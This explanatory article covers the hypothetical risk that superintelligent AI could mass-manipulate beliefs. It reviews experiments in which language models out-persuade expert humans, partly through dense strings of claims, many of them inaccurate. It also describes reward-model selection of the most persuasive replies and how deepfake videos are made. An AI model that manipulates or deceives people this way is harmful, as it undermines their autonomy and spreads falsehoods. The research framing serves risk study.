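# Artificial Superintelligence and Mass Manipulation of Beliefs Through Generated Media

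## What the risk is and which terms it needs

Mass manipulation of beliefs by artificial superintelligence is the hypothetical risk that an AI system far more capable than any human, or the people who control it, could use generated text, conversation, video and coordinated fake accounts to change what a whole population believes. Nobody can test directly whether or how this could happen. Researchers can measure how present AI systems change the opinions of people who talk with them, and then argue about how far the results apply to superintelligence. These arguments often go wrong because "persuasion", "manipulation" and "deception" overlap in ordinary speech, and because the standard measure of persuasion looks like a percentage of people but is not one.

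### Superintelligence and its three forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from philosophy. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) in nearly the same way, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both definitions require breadth, so a program that could out-argue every living politician but do nothing else would not be a superintelligence, though it might be able to change a population's beliefs by itself.

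Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This exclusion is relevant to persuasion because a propaganda ministry may employ thousands of people and still cannot talk with each citizen as one well-informed mind.

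His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. In an online chat it could read everything a listener had ever published before the listener finished typing the next line.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It could hold separate conversations with millions of people and share among them whatever had worked.
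- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that no other animal can. It might find arguments, or weaknesses in its listeners, that would never occur to a human persuader.

The book's view is that any one of these could eventually build the others, so that they differ in what they do well at first and much less in what they could bring about in the end. For reading the evidence, though, the difference counts. Present chatbots already write faster than people, and one model can talk with a great many users at once, so experiments on them have some bearing on speed and on numbers. They have little on quality, where the case rests mostly on the analogy with animals. (Speed has its own limit here: however fast the persuader, the listener reads at the old pace.)

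No artificial superintelligence exists, and forecasts even for human-level AI differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide). The median forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, is 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026).

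### Five kinds of influence and one vaccine message

Researchers at Google DeepMind have sorted the terms for this risk most carefully. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out their scheme, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments based on it.

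Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to influence what a person believes or does, provided that the person could in principle resist it. This definition, from El-Sayed and colleagues, falls between broader ones that include threats and narrower ones that include only reasoned argument. Every letter that tries to win the mother over counts as persuasion.

Rational persuasion gives her relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and is open about its aim. The letter states how often measles puts a child in hospital, how often the vaccine causes a fever, and where the figures come from. If the evidence doesn't hold up when she examines it, the letter fails to persuade her. She also has to be able to understand it. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count a page of unintelligible technical terms as rational persuasion, even if it is accurate.

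Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. For example, a health service might learn that a woman is anxious and sleeps badly, and so send her a photograph of a dying child at two in the morning, with a clock counting down to the end of the appointment period. This is manipulation even though the photograph and the deadline are real.

Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the sender deliberately causes a false belief. Suppose the letter now claims that the vaccine has no side effects and that every other family at the school has already accepted it. The health service knows that both claims are false.

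Coercion is not persuasion, because it takes away her choices. If the service threatens to evict the family unless the boy has his injection, she may well comply without changing her beliefs.

All four messages to the mother have the same goal, which most doctors would call good, so the scheme classifies them by method rather than by goal. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever the result, from outcome harm, the damage caused by the new belief or act. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

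Whether a statement is true and whether the speaker is honest are separate questions. A campaigner who wants to frighten parents away from a vaccine can circulate only genuine reports of children who fell ill in the week after an injection, and leave out how many children had the injection and how many fall ill in any ordinary week. Each sentence is true, but the reader understands the matter less well than before. A nurse who repeats an outdated figure in good faith says something false without trying to deceive anyone. A fact-checker who looks at sentences one at a time will find the nurse's error but miss the campaigner's deception.

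The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to AI systems, since researchers do not agree on what it would mean for a program to intend something. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a definition of deception that partly avoids this problem: the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a steady pattern in a system's output is enough to establish deception, without first settling questions about its inner states. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Many accounts require it, but at least one critic has offered counterexamples. The countdown clock in the mother's letter may be one, since she can see what it is for.

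In practice, a single conversation can mix manipulation with other kinds of persuasion. A fitness coach, for example, might cite sound medical evidence while shaming the client's body. Akbulut and colleagues measured how far people changed their beliefs after talking with an AI model. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative", because a change of mind does not reveal which part of the conversation caused it. Nearly all the numbers in this field measure persuasion in the broad sense, and finding out how much of it was manipulation requires a separate, more difficult measurement.

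### Machines, media and campaigns

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and hold a conversation. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful and polite. It can also be used to make models better at changing people's minds, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

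Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that an AI model has produced or altered. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. An influence operation is an organised campaign to shift public opinion while hiding who runs it or what it is for. States ran such operations long before AI existed, and plenty of synthetic media mislead nobody. An operation may even spread accurate arguments while deceiving people about who is making them.

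### How to read a persuasion experiment

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows the usual design. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, and randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. Each participant in the treatment group talked with a language model instructed to argue for a fixed position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Then everyone rated the statements again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, the news they had seen that week, and everything the researchers didn't record. Any gap between the groups at the end, beyond what chance would produce, was therefore caused by the conversation.

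The persuasive effect is that gap:

persuasive effect = average agreement in the treatment group − average agreement in the control group

If the control group ends at 48 and the treatment group at 58, the effect is 10 points. Papers usually print this as "10 percentage points", which invites the reader to think that one person in ten changed sides. The figure does not mean that. Here are four invented groups of 100 people, each with an average shift of exactly 10 points:

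| What the conversation does | Average shift | People who cross from below 50 to above it |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 move from 30 to 40 | +10 | 0 |
| All 100 move from 45 to 55 | +10 | 100 |
| 20 move from 20 to 70, and 80 stay put | +10 | 20 |
| 50 move from 40 to 70, and 50 recoil from 40 to 30 | +10 | 50 |

In the first group, everyone still disagrees, but a little less firmly. In the last, half the people moved away from the persuader's position. The average is the same in all four groups, so a researcher needs the full spread of answers to tell them apart. Even then, the effect on any one person remains uncertain, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation, and people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time.

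A person's starting answer also limits how much persuasion a study can measure. Someone who already answers 95 out of 100 can move up only five points. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly for their moderate public support.

The studies also used different control groups. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that leaned towards one side, so the effect measured is what a conversation adds to slanted reading. The British study compared conversation with no persuasion at all, so the two studies' effects are not directly comparable.

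People may also report agreement on a rating scale without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and actions, and found sizable effects on political behaviour. The paper treats it as an empirical question whether the conversations that shift attitudes most are also the ones that get people to act.

### From a message to power

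A persuasion experiment covers one or a few conversations with a willing participant. The feared outcome is that a population comes to believe what someone wants it to believe, and that whoever wanted this benefits. Five steps separate the experiment from that outcome.

1. Make a persuasive message. The message may be a text, a video or a whole conversation. This is the step that experiments measure best.
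2. Deliver it. People have to come across the message and give it their attention. Participants in the British study received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges; they stayed for seven on average, about nine minutes, so the conversations evidently held some interest. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will keep up demanding political discussions with an AI system outside a survey, and they call this a critical bottleneck.
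3. Repeat it. Opinions can drift back after a single conversation. A persuader can return to the same person, or surround that person with many voices that seem independent. El-Sayed and colleagues point to long relationships between a user and an AI system, in which influence could proceed in steps too small to notice.
4. Let it compete with other influences. Friends, newspapers, personal experience and rival campaigns all pull on the same beliefs. In most experiments no opponent answers the AI model, and in an election opponents certainly would, quite possibly with AI models of their own.
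5. Turn changed beliefs into power. People have to vote, pay, obey, or keep quiet when they would otherwise have objected, and somebody has to be in a position to use that. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about actors with privileged access to the best post-training methods, who could shape public opinion and so concentrate power further.

The quantities in the first three steps roughly multiply. If, to use invented numbers again, a conversation shifts its listeners by 10 points, one adult in ten has such a conversation, and half of the shift lasts, then the national average moves by 10 × 0.1 × 0.5, or half a point, before any opponent has replied. Doubling either the persuader's effect on each listener or the number of people it reaches would bring that to one point. A superintelligence might raise all three numbers together, for instance as a companion that people choose to talk with every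 day. Whether it could do so is a different question from whether it would write better arguments.

The last step does not follow this arithmetic. A shift of half a point may decide a close election, while a shift of twenty points may give nobody any power in a country where the rulers do not depend on public opinion, or where courts and an opposition can still resist.

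## How conversation with AI changes minds

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from typed conversations between a language model and a paid participant. A chat of about ten minutes shifts the average participant's opinion by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Written messages and skilled human persuaders using the same chat window both produce smaller shifts. The most likely reason is that a language model can quickly present many factual claims, whether or not they are true. The evidence for this explanation is good but has gaps, and the explanation seems to hold much better for opinions than for actions.

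### Talking compared with reading

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their British participants a 200-word persuasive message to read instead of a chat. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with its written message, and the company's larger GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. A nine-minute chat takes far longer than reading 200 words, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of more time and more text.

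Not every study has found this advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial issues in the United States, in which neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the British experiments were much larger, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three points. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes only that conversations of several turns may be more persuasive than single messages.

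### Facts, stories and personal details

In the British experiments, each model received one of eight sets of written instructions, called prompts, chosen at random. One prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Most of the others named a technique from research on human persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (tying a policy to values the listener already holds), or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before making an argument).

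The most successful prompt told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It beat the bare instruction by an average of 2.29 points, or 27%, compared with 1.37 points for the second-best prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction, although both have worked fairly well for human campaigners.

Giving AI personal details about listeners increased its persuasiveness much less than many people had feared. Microtargeting means tailoring a message to the person or group receiving it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that this can only work if people respond differently to the same message, and some researchers dispute that they do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three versions. In the simplest, they gave the model the listener's starting score and the listener's own short explanation of it. In the other two, they trained models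 on this information and nine further facts, including age, education and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point in any version.

This result is evidence against the effectiveness of targeting people by survey profile. It is weaker evidence about a persuader that knows someone well, since an AI companion that someone has confided in for a year would know far more about them than nine survey answers reveal. The comparison group's conversations were also partly tailored, because any chatbot adapts to what the listener has just typed. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already responds to the individual.

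### Training a model to persuade

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried persuasion-specific post-training, and the version that worked best used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. It works in four steps:

1. Collect conversations. The researchers gathered 56,283 persuasive conversations between participants and GPT-4o, with each participant's opinion before and after.
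2. Learn to predict attitude change. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these records. Given any conversation up to some point, the copy estimates how persuasive it will turn out to be. It never talks with anyone.
3. Write several replies. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 possible answers to the listener's latest message.
4. Send the best one. The reward model scores all the drafts, the listener sees only the winner, and the process starts again at the next turn.

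The persuading model learns nothing from this. All the gain comes from selection, so it depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the reward model can rank them. If the true effects of 12 drafts follow a bell curve, the best of them lies on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

expected gain per reply ≈ 1.6 × spread of the drafts × correlation between predicted and true effect

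The factor rises slowly with more drafts (from 1.6 to about 1.9 with 20), and choosing among them hardly helps if they are all nearly the same.

The method added an average of 2.32 points to two freely downloadable Llama models from Meta. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system. The average gain on commercial models was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models produce more uniform drafts, which would lead to a smaller gain under the formula.

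The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points was within the range of chance. Perhaps those conversations succeeded largely because the listeners were receptive, so a model that imitated them learned little about persuasion.

The small Llama model's result depended on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's own service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues, among others, reasonably conclude from the result that anyone with modest computing power could build a strong persuader, but an imitator would also need a comparable reward model and comparable data.

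Ordinary commercial post-training can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and apparently the same size, differed by 3.50 points in persuasiveness in a direct comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study published in *Science*, has the same main figures as the preprint. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, while personalisation and model size had smaller effects.

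### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). Of the claims, 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, but the newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

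Hackenburg and colleagues then selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5. They averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims in each selected conversation, and about one in the average conversation.

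This could mean that falsehoods persuade people, or that a model asked for two dozen facts runs short of ones it can state correctly. To test this, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about which explanation is right.

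### AI against expert humans

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a good human persuader would achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, provides that comparison. It reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener rated one of ten British policy proposals, then talked with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader without being told which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the information prompt.

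| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their own effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Online workers, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 online workers after four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | Returning debaters, after two 4-hour coaching sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |
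| 19 professional canvassers | From a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All but one of the leads come from a single statistical analysis that pools the three experiments. The exception, 4.1 points over the coached debaters, comes from a second analysis in the same paper, which compares each group with the AI persuaders in its own experiment. In that analysis, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, so 4.1 should be compared with 6.0. Most of that 1.9-point drop could be noise, because the debaters' own persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which chance could easily produce.

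The debaters voted on which proposals they wanted to argue for, and could win up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. In coaching, they practised against the AI model that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the model would have written at any point. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9.

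The researchers also counted the people who changed sides. Among listeners who began by opposing the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI model. For the various human groups the share was between 24% and 34%. (All these effects shrank a great deal over the following months, for human and AI persuaders alike.)

The rules partly favored the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while waiting for the listener's reply. Typing is also a handicap for debaters, who train to speak, and for canvassers, who usually meet people face to face. The listeners were strangers, so none of the persuaders had the trust that a doctor or an old friend starts with. The experiments therefore show that AI is better than expert humans at persuading strangers by text. This includes a large and growing share of political messaging, but not most of the ways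 people influence those who know them.

### Slowing the AI model down

AI's lead disappeared in one experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI models wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. The restricted version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

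The waiting was easy to arrange, but language models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the instructed length every day, from the average so far:

next target = (goal − share of data collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

If the model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the data, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. The final average was 55.

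Under these limits, the AI models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models without limits. Because listeners were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is good evidence that the limits caused the drop. The experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the shorter messages, because the two were always applied together.

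The listeners' own ratings suggest that the limits mostly deprived them of information. With the limits in place, they rated the arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell by roughly half as much, and they found the restricted version more human.

### Does the number of claims explain it?

Claim density is the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think it explains much of AI's advantage, and their two studies provide several kinds of evidence for this.

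In the earlier study, prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The Llama models also made more claims when the reward model made them more persuasive. In the expert comparison, the unrestricted AI models made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. It also predicted differences among the human groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysis no longer found a clear difference between humans and AI.

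These results don't prove that making more claims persuades people, because the researchers assigned prompts and speed limits at random but never varied the number of claims independently. A model told to include a lot of evidence also writes longer, better organised and perhaps more authoritative messages, and any of those changes could explain the persuasion. In the expert comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out organisation or authority. There were also only 13 groups, each providing one data point. In the earlier study, the estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

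The result for coached debaters doesn't fit well with the theory that the number of claims determines persuasiveness. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies between four and five claims afterwards. The restricted AI models made about 12 but were no more persuasive. When the analysis includes these models, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would predict, though the interval just includes zero. The debaters evidently persuaded people more with each claim, or with the rest of what they wrote, than the AI models did.

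A cleaner experiment would vary only the claims, which is difficult. Lin and colleagues (2025) came close by forbidding models to use facts and evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the missing facts may not explain a loss of persuasiveness.

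Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in at least three ways. Each claim might persuade the listener a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that this listener finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. The last possibility is the most worrying, since the content would then hardly matter. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between the three with their data.

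### True and false claims

Listeners in the expert comparison were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with changes of opinion.

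The earlier study points the same way. The number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference to persuasion once the analysis held the total number of claims constant. This suggests that replacing a true claim with a false one neither helps nor hurts the persuader, though it saves a propagandist the effort of finding out what is true.

Listeners resist better when they know something about the subject and have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards one of two options. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or a human who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful. They went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it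 argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human partners. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for the wrong answer, but it still misled people less than half the time, and its influence declined as the quiz went on. A claim about British housing policy is much harder to check against one's own knowledge than the answer to a trivia question, and a listener who accepts a false claim loses no money.

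Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation for AI's success, that the models express more conviction than people do. The expert comparison tested this by counting emphatic words and hedges. The AI models used fewer of both than the humans did, and adjusting for these differences did not shrink their lead. Confident wording therefore doesn't explain the AI models' lead in the expert comparison, though it may have helped them in the quiz.

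An AI is also less persuasive when people distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans to correct misconceptions they held about economic policy. Some participants first read a short warning that the model was biased against their own party. The warning reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28%, leaving most of it intact.

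### Differences between models

Chen and colleagues compared seven commercial models from 2025 with each other and with campaign advertising. Their 19,145 participants discussed one of two American questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, or whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The main results are based on how many people took the persuader's side. An effect of 20 percentage points means that 20 more people in every hundred did so than in a comparison group that heard no argument, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the British ones.

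On tuition fees, the chatbots had an average effect of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a figure from their own earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the two samples. That earlier study used an older Claude model and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. The newer comparison is uneven because the videos lasted between 30 and 60 seconds, while the median conversation took seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot. The chatbots had a larger effect per person, but a campaign can show a short video to far more people than will sit through a chat.

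A second experiment used newer models and always argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. The order resembles that of the first experiment, though neighbours on the list are too close to separate with any confidence. It also depends on the prompt:

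| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 with the plain instruction did as well as the best version of Claude. The information prompt cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half, although it had been the best of eight prompts in the British study from which Chen and colleagues copied it. Advice about how to make a model persuasive evidently goes out of date, or at least does not apply to every model.

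To find out why, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers was not associated with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as telling the listener to ring a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain instruction. However, the changes of opinion may have led to the calls to action, since a chatbot has more reason to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded. The rating for sources and numbers also does not count claims, and a message can make ten checkable claims without citing anything. These results therefore weaken the claim-density account but do not contradict it outright.

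### From opinions to actions

In the last of the four expert experiments, the researchers measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

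The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener compared with a chat about something else, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Slightly more people donated after talking with Claude, and those who did gave larger amounts. The money was real, but the listeners had only just received it and could lose at most a pound.

The main action studied in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* was signing a real petition. AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

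How much an approach changed opinions did not predict how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. With so few conditions, a moderate link could have gone undetected, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 with 15 conditions, or about 0.71 with eight, to be statistically significant by the usual test.

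The result for the information prompt is harder to dismiss. This prompt was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions about a petition but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine every technique. How much participants said they had learned was closely related to how much their opinions changed, but not clearly related to whether they signed.

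Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. Facts may persuade the unconvinced, while sympathisers may only need someone to ask them, or to help them plan when and how to act. Someone who wants power over a population could therefore find the people who already agree and get them to act, with little need to change beliefs. Studies that measure only opinions will underestimate this method, and claim density is a poor guide to who would be good at it.

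### Paid listeners

Nearly all the listeners in these experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. The British studies recruited adults fluent in English, and the expert comparison and petition experiments paid them about £12 an hour. Random assignment makes comparisons within such a group fair, but it doesn't make the group resemble people who would never sign up for a study or who would close the chat when a chatbot brought up immigration.

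Payment matters especially because the strongest effects required a lot of reading. In the expert comparison, an unrestricted AI model sent almost 300 words at a time, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people had to read a good part of that for 37 claims to have any influence. Someone reading on a phone on the bus can stop after the first paragraph. If the number of claims really drives persuasion, unpaid readers are most likely to abandon the method that works best on paid ones. In the petition experiments, by contrast, all eight strategies worked fairly well and the choice among them mattered much less. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle there is getting people into the conversation at all.

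## What synthetic video, images and voices add

Watching a video takes less effort than having a conversation, because the viewer doesn't have to respond. Persily, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, gives two possible reasons to fear synthetic media. It might be uniquely persuasive, or it might reach larger audiences than other media do. Experiments so far give little support to the first reason. Viewers often fail to recognise generated clips, but video changes their attitudes only slightly more than a transcript of the same words does. Synthetic media may also make people doubt authentic footage, though experiments on this have had mixed results.

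### How the clips are made

Most current video generators use diffusion, a method in which a model learns to remove noise. In outline it works like this:

1. Add noise. Developers take a real clip with a caption and mix random static into it: noisy clip = √a × clip + √(1 − a) × noise. The number a runs from 1, which leaves the clip untouched, to 0, which leaves only static.
2. Learn to estimate the noise. The model receives the noisy clip, the value of a and the caption, and estimates what noise went in. To do this well over a vast number of clips, it has to pick up what kitchens and press conferences look like and how people move in them.
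3. Start from static. For a new clip, the model receives pure noise and a written instruction. It estimates the noise, removes a little, and repeats this until a clean clip remains.
4. Follow the text. At each step the model makes one estimate with the instruction and one without, and the generator exaggerates the difference: estimate used = without text + w × (with text − without text). A larger w ties the clip more closely to the instruction, usually at some cost in variety.

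Details in a video also have to stay the same from frame to frame. A man's blue coat must still be blue when he sits down, so generators clean up the frames of a clip together. They usually work on a compressed version to reduce the computing needed. LTX-Video, a model from Lightricks, first compresses clips by a factor of 192 (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025, *Synthetic Realities*). It can produce five seconds of video in two seconds on one Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, those two seconds cost about a sixth of a cent.

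Face replacement starts with footage of an actor playing the scene. A model then redraws the actor's face as someone else's in every frame while keeping the expression. Because the room, hands and timing are real, the model has less to get wrong, but someone has to film a performance. In voice cloning, a model condenses recordings of a person into a set of numbers that describe the voice, and a speech generator uses them to read any script in that voice. Sarfraz and colleagues cite work by Barrington and colleagues (2025) in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

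Generated clips have also become longer and gained sound. Stable Video Diffusion, an earlier generator, made clips of two to four seconds, while the 2025 experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues used clips of roughly 8 to 12 seconds. Google's Veo 3 adds background noise and speech that matches the speaker's lip movements. Wan VACE, an open-source model from Alibaba, can build a clip around a reference picture, which helps keep a character consistent between shots. A longer film still requires joining many shots, and a face or a room can change from one to the next.

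Low cost also improves quality, because makers can discard the failures. The five designers who produced the clips for Sarfraz and colleagues generated several candidates for each scene and kept the best. This is the same method as drafting 12 replies and sending the best one, except that a person chose the clips.

### Can viewers tell?

People were already poor at recognising synthetic media before the current generators appeared. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers covering several media and found an overall accuracy of about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Help seems to raise accuracy somewhat. In the research on faces reviewed in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection.

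In a more recent test, run in November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants classified 62.5% correctly. They did about equally well on generated clips (61.5%) and filmed ones (63.5%), so they had no strong tendency to call clips real or fake. The overall score is higher than in the older studies, but the material was different and the researchers had picked their clips after a pilot test, so the difference doesn't mean that people have improved.

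An accuracy of 62% is less useful in a social media feed than in an experiment where half the clips are synthetic. Suppose one clip in a hundred is synthetic and a viewer judges as the participants did. Among 10,000 clips, the viewer would correctly flag about 62 of the 100 synthetic ones but would also flag about 3,600 of the 9,900 real ones, or some 59 real clips for each synthetic one caught. Viewers who expected fewer synthetic clips would presumably flag fewer real ones, but they would also catch fewer synthetic ones.

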